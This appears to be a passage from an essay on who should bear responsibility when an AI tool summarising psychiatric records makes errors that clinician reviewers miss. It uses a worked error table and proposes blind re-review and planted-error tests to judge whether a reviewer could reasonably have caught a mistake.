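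Suppose an AI makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 cases. Fifteen are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 95% of them. Five are hard to spot, such as a missing line about past mania, and reviewers catch 30% of them. On average, reviewers would miss about four errors, most of them the hard ones.

| | Errors made | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 15 | 14.25 | 0.75 |
| Hard to spot | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
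| Total | 20 | 15.75 | 4.25 |

A quarter of the AI's errors are hard to spot, but they make up 82% of the errors that reach patients (3.5 / 4.25). An investigator who sees only the harmful cases will mostly be looking at errors that a typical reviewer would have missed. These errors will seem obvious in hindsight, and nobody will be investigating the 16 or so errors that reviewers caught.

On the same figures, all 20 errors would have reached patients without reviewers, so the objection is a reason to change who takes the blame, not to remove the reviewer. A harmed patient also needs somebody who can explain what happened, apologise and correct the treatment, and software cannot take on that obligation.

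Each party should be responsible for what it controls. A psychiatrist controls whether they open the record, talk to the patient and act on a warning. The clinic controls how many cases the psychiatrist has to review in an hour, and the vendor controls what the screen shows. After an incident, the clinic can give the same case, with the same screen and time limit, to ten colleagues who do not know the outcome, to find out whether the psychiatrist could reasonably have caught the error. It should mix the case in with ordinary ones, since people look harder when they know something is wrong. If eight of the ten miss the error, disciplining the psychiatrist who signed would be unfair and would not prevent the next error.

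This test does not bind a court, and a law like the one in Illinois may still hold the professional responsible. But before introducing the tool, an employer can promise in writing to support and insure clinicians who follow the review procedure. A clinic that will not promise this probably does not trust its own safeguards.

The objection holds fully for any type of error that reviewers cannot catch. If planted-error tests show that psychiatrists almost never notice when a summary leaves out a manic episode, their signatures give patients almost no protection against that omission. The clinic then has to add a different check, such as asking every patient about mania in person, or stop using the AI for that task.
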